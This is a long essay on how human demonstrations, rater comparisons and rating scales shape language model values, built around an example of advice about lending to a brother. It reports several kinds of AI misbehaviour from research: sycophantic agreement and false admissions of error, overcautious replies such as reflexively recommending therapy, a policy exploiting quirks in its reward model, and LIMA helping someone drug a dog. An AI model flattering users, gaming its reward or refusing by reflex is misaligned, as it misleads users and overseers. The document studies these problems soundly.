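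Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that is right, a few writers with a consistent style can set the model's style. It is less clear whether they can also set its values. Pretraining data presumably includes both stern and generous advice about lending to relatives, so a small set of answers might select one kind as easily as it selects a tone, but the comparisons with other chatbots did not test this.

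LIMA came closest to such a test on safety. The researchers wrote partial or full refusals, with explanations, for the 13 training prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. LIMA had no control model trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

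The model's answers were inconsistent. When a user asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, it replied that it is unethical to try to break up a happy couple. But when another user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended Benadryl and began explaining how to give it. The 13 refusals had not reliably conveyed whatever view the researchers held of other people's interests.

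Later work suggests that LIMA's success was narrower than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the LIMA-trained model got many answers wrong, yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own instructions, preferred its answers more often than the other model's. The small set of demonstrations had evidently taught the model to write in a way that judges like without teaching it to answer correctly. LIMA's 43% also measured preference, so it may overstate the model's ability for the same reason.

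The idea that a small group can write a model's character still appealed to organisations with their own principles. *ABC Align* (2024) starts from LIMA and uses one organisation's AI principles directly in creating its fine-tuning data, on the hypothesis that a model can absorb them without becoming less capable. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project, from 2021, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset built around chosen values made models follow those values more closely when answering questions.

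### Editing and written criticism

Writing from scratch is slow, and by 2023 models could often produce a decent draft. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested that raters might edit a model's answers or criticise them in words. A rater who wanted the first answer about the brother to mention practical help could add it or write that it was missing.

However, an editor starts with a draft that already contains the model's decisions. If the draft advises against the loan, the editor can reverse the advice, but is more likely to improve the answer without changing its advice. Whatever the editor leaves unchanged counts in training as if the editor had written it. An edited answer can therefore keep values from the draft that no rater chose, such as treating the loan as a question about money and not about the brother's welfare.

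For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia had different annotators criticize answers and edit them. They worked with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five people reviewed each answer. Each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback, opening with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three reviews whose verdicts agreed most, because early checks suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. The editors then revised the answer to follow the feedback and summarized their changes. The dataset has feedback on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

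This design gives most of the discretion to the reviewers. Early on, editors often made the changes they personally thought were needed instead of following the feedback. The team classed these as bad edits, had the tasks redone, and trained a reward model to score edits that followed the feedback higher than the bad ones. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors left to themselves preferred deleting to writing because it is easier, so some of what looked like personal opinion may have been an attempt to save effort.

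The reviewers' freedom also had limits. The team filtered out unsafe prompts, which removed many of the subjects on which values clash most openly. Discarding outliers also removes unusual views, but only when they lead to an unusual verdict. Two reviewers might both call the advice about the brother "mostly helpful", one finding it too harsh on him and the other too soft. The team would keep both reviews, and the editor would still have to choose between them.

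Editing also exposed a weakness in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback on a chatbot's draft and another to revise the draft using that feedback before the user saw it. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. The researchers suspect that the loss was the cause. Human editors keep most of a draft's words, especially near the beginning, so a model can predict most of the tokens in an edited answer by copying the draft. A human edit that turns "lend" into "don't lend" may reverse the advice, but it affects only one or two of the hundreds of terms in the loss. The copying stopped once the team added reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to score real edits above unchanged drafts.

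The contribution of the written feedback is less clear. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the starting chatbot scored 85.0. Revision with feedback, before any reinforcement learning, raised the score to 86.4, and revision by a model trained without feedback lowered it to 84.5. These gaps are about the size of the margin of error. On the easier prompts of another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the model trained without feedback did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4.

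The reviewers' priorities can still influence models that were never trained on a sentence they wrote. Wang and colleagues had the system revise answers to more than 20,000 prompts and fine-tuned other models on the results. One of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. Much of the gain probably came from the drafts, which a stronger chatbot had written. But fine-tuning on the revised answers would also pass on any habit the reviewers had, such as asking for more practical suggestions.

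### Screening and review

Writers may have less freedom than this suggests, because developers choose them carefully and check what they produce. At Meta, for example, Touvron and colleagues gave applicants four tests. The first covered grammar, reading and writing style. The second asked 42 questions, partly about sensitive topics, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers, and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote at least six answers, which Meta's staff scored by hand. Reviewers then read the demonstrations written by those who passed, and approved, corrected or rejected each one.

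However, reviewers at this last stage rejected bad answers but did not choose among acceptable ones. They had to check that an answer fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no language errors and avoided the forbidden categories, such as encouraging crime or abuse. Both answers about the brother meet all four conditions, so a reviewer would have had to approve the first even if they thought it heartless, and the second even if they disapproved of lending to relatives. The model would have learned to imitate whichever answer the writer submitted.

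That reply is more convincing about review than about screening. Meta rejected applicants who disagreed with it too often on sensitive topics, so it had narrowed the range of views before anyone wrote a demonstration. But a successful applicant could still have differed from Meta on about eight of the 42 questions. The screening also covered only the topics that Meta thought to test, which may not have included family loans.

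Review probably limited writers' stylistic choices more than the values they expressed. Meta's reviewers could rewrite an answer to improve its structure, cohesion or style, so they might have broken up a writer's long sentences, but they had no similar permission to change the advice. Rejections came with written feedback, though, and writers may have learned from it to submit whatever they expected to pass. If so, some of the reviewers' preferences would have reached the model without appearing in any rule.

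## How much does a rater decide when choosing between two answers?

Suppose the user with the unreliable brother ends the question with "I think I should help him out again, don't you?" and a chatbot produces two answers. The deferential one praises the user's generosity and says they know their brother best. The candid one points out that he hasn't repaid the earlier loans and probably won't repay this one. A rater who writes an answer can combine the two, but a rater who compares them can only pick one, which conveys at most one bit of information. That choice can still matter a great deal, because training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

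### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

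The reward model learns the scores by minimizing a loss on each comparison:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss, because only the difference between them matters. When a rater picks the less bad of two terrible answers about the brother, that choice doesn't record that both are terrible.

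Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the deferential answer. If Δ is its lead in score, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ), which is lowest when σ(Δ) is 0.6. The lead is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At this point, anyone who knows the lead can still work back to the 60%.

### From scores to answers

The split among raters largely disappears when the developer trains the language model on these scores. Reinforcement learning seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

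$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the language model during training and π₀ is the model it started as. The KL divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far apart their probabilities are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

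If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.1, training makes the deferential answer e^(0.405/0.1) times as likely as the candid one. That is 1.5^10, or about 58, so the model gives the deferential answer about 98% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other majorities.

| Raters who prefer the deferential answer | Lead in score | How often the trained model gives it |
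|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Going from 50% to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only 0.06. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the same people would in theory have kept the split at 60 to 40. Reinforcement learning would do so here only if λ were 1.

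The example assumes that the reward model learned the 60% split exactly, that training reached the best solution, and that no third answer competed with these two. The result also depends on the two answers starting out equally likely. If the original model gave the deferential answer only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 37%. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so the arithmetic also applies to it, with the same reservations.

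In practice the penalty can be far smaller. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a λ of 0.001 for Anthropic's early assistant and suspected that they could have done without the penalty. At that value, dropping the candid answer entirely would incur a penalty of less than 0.001. The main limit on their models was that training stopped well before it reached the theoretical optimum.

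Stopping early was sensible, because training also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train a language model and the other only to score its answers. The two sets of scores were similar at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the higher scores. The language model had begun to exploit quirks of that reward model that no rater had asked for.

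Raters' preferences may not fit a single score. Lambert traces the justification for using one to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain conditions, such as not being circular. He argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. For example, 60% of raters might prefer the deferential answer to the candid one, 60% the candid one to a list of questions for the user to consider, and 60% the list to the deferential answer. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these preferences by giving all three answers the same score, so the reward model would not learn any of the majority preferences.

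### Anthropic's instructions

How many raters prefer a deferential answer depends on what the developer has asked them to look for. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

In Anthropic's helpfulness task, crowdworkers opened a conversation by asking the model for any kind of help with text, such as advice or editing. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the worker continued the conversation from the one they judged more helpful and honest. Anthropic's only firm guidance on honesty was that "lying isn't helpful". Workers decided what the conversation was about as well as which response was better, and each choice influenced the next pair they saw. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred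 a response, but Anthropic used this only to discard the weakest preferences.

Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data collected so far. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, these workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, when coin flips would have produced 50%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 raters in Anthropic's dataset and only one for each prompt. A 60% preference like the one in the example therefore never appears as a split vote on one pair. The reward model has to infer it from many similar pairs, and a few busy workers may have judged most of them.

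For harmlessness, Anthropic reversed the question by asking workers to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and choose the *more* harmful response. Training then treated the other response as better. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two tasks did much worse than chance on the other. A label could therefore depend more on which task the worker was doing than on what the worker believed.

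The reversal also meant that the data contained few examples of a very good reply to someone who persists with a harmful request, because each conversation continued from the worse response and kept deteriorating. A flat refusal was enough to count as the better answer. Bai and colleagues think this is why some early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, but workers couldn't ask for that by picking the worse of two responses.

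### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues tested whether the workers' choices, made with so little guidance, followed any principles that other people would recognize. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They compare raters with judges, drawing partly on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which a judge has to weigh against one another. Raters can agree that a reply to someone who feels tired and can't concentrate should be accurate, refer them to an expert and avoid alarming them, but they may still choose different replies because they weigh these aims differently.

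Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply each of the 21 principles separately and sorted the pairs into cases of consensus, conflict and indifference, where no principle favours either answer. The principles include being obedient to the user and avoiding harm to the user. In the loan example, obedience might favour the deferential answer and avoiding harm the candid one, which would make the pair a conflict.

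Human choices went against a consensus 14.4% of the time in the PKU data and 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's. When principles conflicted, the researchers ranked them by how often each one won, using a method similar to chess ratings. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every time. The low rank of helpfulness is weak evidence of the workers' own values, because Anthropic had asked them only which response was more harmful.

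Buyl and colleagues then checked whether models trained on these choices ranked the principles the same way. They measured the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders. This share is 0% for identical rankings and would average 50% for unrelated ones.

| Compared with the human ranking | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
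| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 language model before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral language model before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral language model after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models stayed close to the raters, but the language models were far from them before training and no closer afterwards. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass raters' discretion on to a language model. If so, the amplification in the loan example would be much less worrying.

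The experiment doesn't establish this, though, because RLHF had trained the language models to write answers, while Buyl and colleagues asked them which of two finished answers was better. The Llama model went against the consensus in about two-thirds of the Anthropic cases both before and after training, compared with the half expected from random choice. A model that does worse than chance is probably bad at the task, or at least at this version of it, and its choices are weak evidence of what it would write. The researchers asked for a choice because the probability a model assigns to text it would rarely produce can be unreliable. A more direct test would compare the answers the models write before and after training.

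The figures for the raters also depend heavily on GPT-4o, because its judgments defined the consensus. The researchers give this as the reason GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. They acknowledge that deciding whether an answer respects even a single principle can require discretion. A "consensus" can also consist of one principle that GPT-4o marked as relevant and 20 that it did not.

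No rater had seen the principles, but those who labelled the PKU data worked with 19 categories of harm. When judging safety, they had to rank an answer with none of these harms above an answer with any. That may be why they departed from the consensus half as often, though their pairs may also have been easier. The reward models trained on Anthropic's data departed from the consensus in about 22% of cases, less often than the raters they had learned from. This would be expected if some of the raters' departures were careless mistakes, since such mistakes follow no pattern that a reward model could learn.

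### The answers on offer

Raters cannot express a value if neither answer expresses it. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, raters will rarely be able to choose it, and the developer could easily conclude that nobody wanted it.

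To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers by hand, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from what the survey calls survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to values that emphasize self-expression.

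People in every country differed widely on both scales. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Their scores matched those of only 41% of people. The study's design favours this result somewhat, because people chose among answers that the researchers had designed to be far apart, while the models wrote freely. The main analysis also excludes every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Still, the design probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

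Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably raise these shares, since a model can vary its wording and still give the same secular advice.

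The researchers then tested how much this matters for training. They had GPT-4o play a rater with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer, and label three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. They fine-tuned models on each set. When the candidates came from repeated runs of one model, or from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the preferred value barely more than the originals did. In the third set, a single model had written four answers at once after being told to make them represent diverse values. Models fine-tuned on that set beat the originals in around 70–90% of cases.

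The artificial rater was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the candidate answers. A rater who always picks the more traditional answer has almost no effect if the two answers rarely differ in how traditional they are. The less the answers differ in the values they express, the less a model can learn from even a unanimous choice.

Meta used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Asking for diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, so many sets still lacked one or the other. The method also gives a great deal of influence to whoever writes the instruction and to the model that interprets it. If the researchers had asked for four answers in diverse tones, a rater could have chosen between a warm refusal to lend to the brother and a brisk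 one.

Earlier raters can also narrow the choice for later ones. For a second batch of 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues typically generated 16 responses and used a reward model trained on the first batch to pick the best. In a third batch, workers compared responses from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues knew that this training makes a model's responses less varied, and tried to compensate by using several versions at once. If the first raters had favoured deference in cases like the brother's, later raters would have seen fewer candid answers and had less chance to correct that preference.

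### Agreement and confidence

The deferential answer about the brother is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised arguments more when the user claimed to like them, and often gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

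Because all five AI assistants had been trained with human feedback, Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of their sycophancy in raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs not used to fit it, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a rater would prefer an answer, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

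No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Even so, under the assumptions of the loan example, training would turn a 56% preference into a 92% one. This simple arithmetic can mislead because real answers differ in many ways at once. For example, when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers for the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because sycophancy was competing with other features that the reward model scored highly. The answers were still less truthful than those they got by optimizing for the same reward model prompted to value truth.

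Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, however. If the brother had repaid every earlier loan and the user said so, the rater should prefer an answer that accepts this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers.

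In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the effect weak and note that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They take this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

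Their caution about the cause is reasonable, but "weak" describes the raters' choices, not necessarily the trained model. Excluding ties, raters in Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the majority in the loan example. Even if they usually had good reason to, a reward model might learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise this possibility.

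The preference for more agreeable answers also varied with who was choosing and what they were judging. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. High stakes almost removed the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data but doubled it in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task puts people in different roles. Chatbot Arena voters may pick what they personally like, while raters in a study of values may think harder about what an assistant should do. The candidate answers also differed between datasets, so roles may be only part of the explanation.

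Raters can also favour an answer for sounding well informed. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Reward models trained on the workers' choices made similar mistakes. In one test, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the second much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, so they may have been unlike anything in the training data. But in all three of the cases that a reward model got most confidently wrong, it had scored a polished and misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

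A single choice like this does not show whether the rater liked detail, missed the mistake or believed that an assistant should always try to help. Likewise, the deferential answer about the brother could win because it is shorter. To learn that the rater cared about length rather than deference, a reward model would need other pairs in which the deferential answer was longer and lost.

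## What changes when a rater scores answers on a scale?

A rater who compares the deferential answer about the brother with the candid one records which is better, but not whether either is good. A rating scale also records how good each answer is, because each gets its own number. But the rater then has to decide what the numbers mean, which a comparison doesn't require.

### What a 5 means

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had raters score answers from 1 to 7. Their guidelines defined a 1 as a terrible answer that was useless or could do real damage, and a 7 as an answer that the rater could think of no way to improve, but they didn't describe a 5. Two raters could therefore agree about every merit and fault of the candid answer and still score it differently. One might give it a 5 because it beats most chatbots' advice, and another might give it a 3 because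 a wise friend would have done better.

Describing the ends of the scale didn't make raters use them the same way either. Bansal and colleagues gave the same guidelines to human raters and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The humans gave a large share of answers a perfect 7, while the model gave a 7 less than 5% of the time.

A reward model can learn from scores by regression, which means predicting the number itself. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each score to a value *a*′ between 0 and 1 and used this loss:

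$$L = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

*f*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's output for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, a score of 5 becomes 0.67. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the regression loss depends on the level of each score as well as the difference between them. Suppose a rater gives two bad answers a 1 and a 2. A reward model that predicted 6 and 7 would get the difference right, but its regression loss would be 0.69 for each answer.

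When raters disagree, a reward model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average score. If half of them give a deferential answer a 7 and half give it a 1, the model learns to predict a 4, as it would if they all found the answer mediocre.

Averaging scores also takes into account how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose three of five raters mildly prefer a deferential answer, scoring it 5 and a candid one 4, while the other two consider the deferential answer a serious failure, scoring it 2 and the candid one 7. The deferential answer would win a direct comparison by three votes to two, and reinforcement learning could then train the model to give that kind of answer almost every time. With averaged scores, the candid answer wins by 5.2 to 3.8.

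Whether that is fairer depends on whether the numbers mean the same thing to every rater. Each of the two dissenters affects the gap five times as much as a member of the majority. They may care five times as much about candour, or they may just use the whole scale, and the regression loss is the same in either case.

### One score, several scores or a graded preference

An overall score leaves the rater to weigh an answer's qualities against one another. On a five-point scale, a rater might give the deferential answer a 3 because it is kind but withholds an obvious warning, and the candid answer a 3 because its warning is sound but it suggests no way of helping the brother. If asked which one the user should read, the same rater might pick the candid answer without hesitation. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain that they collected preferences as well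 as scores because two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even when one is preferable.

A team at Nvidia had annotators score each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores show whether an answer lost marks for being wrong or for being long. They also mean that the developer, rather than the rater, must decide how much each quality should count. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, a reward model trained on the helpfulness score alone got 93.0, slightly more than the 92.4 for one trained on all five. None of the five scores is for candour or respect for the user's choices, so a rater with views on either would have to express them through one of the five, most likely helpfulness.

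The same annotators then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and Wang and colleagues recorded the strength of this preference, *m*, as 1, 2 or 3. Annotators could not rate two answers as equally good, because the team wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings. The only alternative to choosing one answer was to reject both as invalid.

There are two ways to use the strength of a preference in the Bradley–Terry loss:

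$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The margin version, which Touvron and colleagues introduced at Meta, requires the chosen answer to lead by more when the rater's preference is stronger. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating the comparison *m* times, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If the chosen answer leads by two points and the rater called it much better, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31.

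On RewardBench, the scaled version scored 92.7 and the other two 91.5. The best scaled model and the best regression model were within 0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the two approaches work about equally well. They got their top score, 94.1, by combining them. But RewardBench mostly tests for differences in quality, correctness and safety, so these results don't show which format better preserves a rater's views about family loans.

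How the developer combines judgments can matter more than the loss. Under the scaled loss, the two raters who think the candid answer is much better would outweigh the three who think the deferential one is slightly better, with a combined weight of six against three. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair, to guard against outliers. Their method would keep the three mild preferences, drop the two strong ones and record a slight preference for the deferential answer.

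They also excluded the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar judgments were far apart, and the 22% on which the average rounded to zero. Two slight preferences for one answer and one for the other would round to zero. These steps raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the discarded disagreement was surely careless work, but the procedure would also discard a real dispute about what people owe their relatives.

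### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal and colleagues tested whether scoring answers and comparing them produce the same preferences. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They hired 13 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score the answers one at a time, and 13 others to compare them in pairs. The researchers combined three workers' judgments on each item, then treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

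| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In the paper's tables, the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo; the introduction swaps these figures. Both figures overstate how much the formats conflicted, because they count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Scores produced ties in 40.8% of pairs and comparisons in 30.9%. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

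The number of ties depends on the procedure as well as the raters. The researchers rounded each answer's average score, so answers averaging 4.7 and 5.3 would tie. On the comparison form, the tie button carried an instruction to use it sparingly.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from using different people for the two tasks. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the combined choices of three others doing the same task, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between formats in the table under the same rule. Combined judgments should be steadier than one person's, so format may still have had an effect, but its size is hard to tell.

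The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo avoid this problem because the same model did both tasks. Its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, though it judged many pairs to be ties and picked opposite winners in only 8.9%.

For a smaller set of answers, the workers also explained their judgments. According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. The paper's worked example suggests the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer contained a blank. Workers who scored the longer answer listed the instructions it had broken and gave it a 2, while the shorter answer got a 4. But two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of those two found the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison".

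Three workers compared two summaries of a video game series, and all chose the more detailed one. When workers scored the summaries instead, the more detailed summary received the lower score, and one worker complained that it simply copied the source text.

These examples are too few to show which qualities each format favours, but they suggest how the format can change a verdict. A rater who scores a single answer can judge it only by the instructions and their own expectations, while a rater who compares two answers can also see what one has and the other lacks. For example, a rater may find the deferential answer about the brother pleasant until they see another that mentions the unpaid loans.

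Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 people score answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compare the same answers in pairs. The annotators were volunteers from a postgraduate computer science course at the University of Birmingham, not professional raters. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

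A student's scores matched their comparisons 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed when comparing the same pair (59%). If a tie in either format counts as compatible with any verdict, the 60% rises to 88%. In the remaining 12% or so of cases, the student favored one answer when scoring and the other when comparing, a rate close to the 14% in Bansal and colleagues' study.

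The students didn't repeat either task, so some of the reversals may reflect the ordinary inconsistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found when people repeated their comparisons.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for developers' frequent assumption that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons. But the amount of disagreement over a pair of answers in one format was only weakly correlated, at 0.2, with the amount in the other. A developer who discards contested pairs would therefore remove largely different pairs depending on which format the raters used.

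The Nvidia data look far more consistent. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference, compared with 0.55 for the students. Wang and colleagues removed outliers and combined several annotators' judgments, which reduces noise. Their annotators, who worked for the data company Scale AI, also scored both answers immediately before choosing between them. Someone who has just given the candid answer a 4 and the deferential one a 2 is unlikely to prefer the deferential one.

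Even then, the scores missed some preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still had an overall preference 45.5% of the time. Each annotator had to pick an answer because there was no tie option, but they could have disagreed about which one. Some of these preferences may have been too slight to matter, but a developer with only the scores would have had to treat all these pairs as ties.

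### How the test format favours a training format

Format also matters when developers test the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the feedback for both, because that much human feedback would have been too expensive. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers kept the one each reward model rated highest. Human workers judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by scoring each separately.

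Training the reward model on comparisons had a clear advantage over training it on scores only when the workers also tested the answers by comparing them. In that test, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time. Using the reward model trained on scores to select answers raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When workers scored the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

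Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on feedback in the same format. With human judges, the evidence for half of this claim is weak, because one of the two leads was a negligible 0.7 points. The pattern was clearer for both formats with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different kind of reward model. The model trained on scores won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge scored answers, and the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge compared them.

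The difference between the two loss functions doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers also turned the scores into preferences and trained a reward model on them with the loss normally used for comparisons. That model still did better than the one trained on direct comparisons when the judge gave scores, and worse when the judge compared answers. Something in the judgments evidently carried over, but a model made those judgments, so the experiment can't show that human raters' judgments would have the same effect.

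### When the same rater gives different scores

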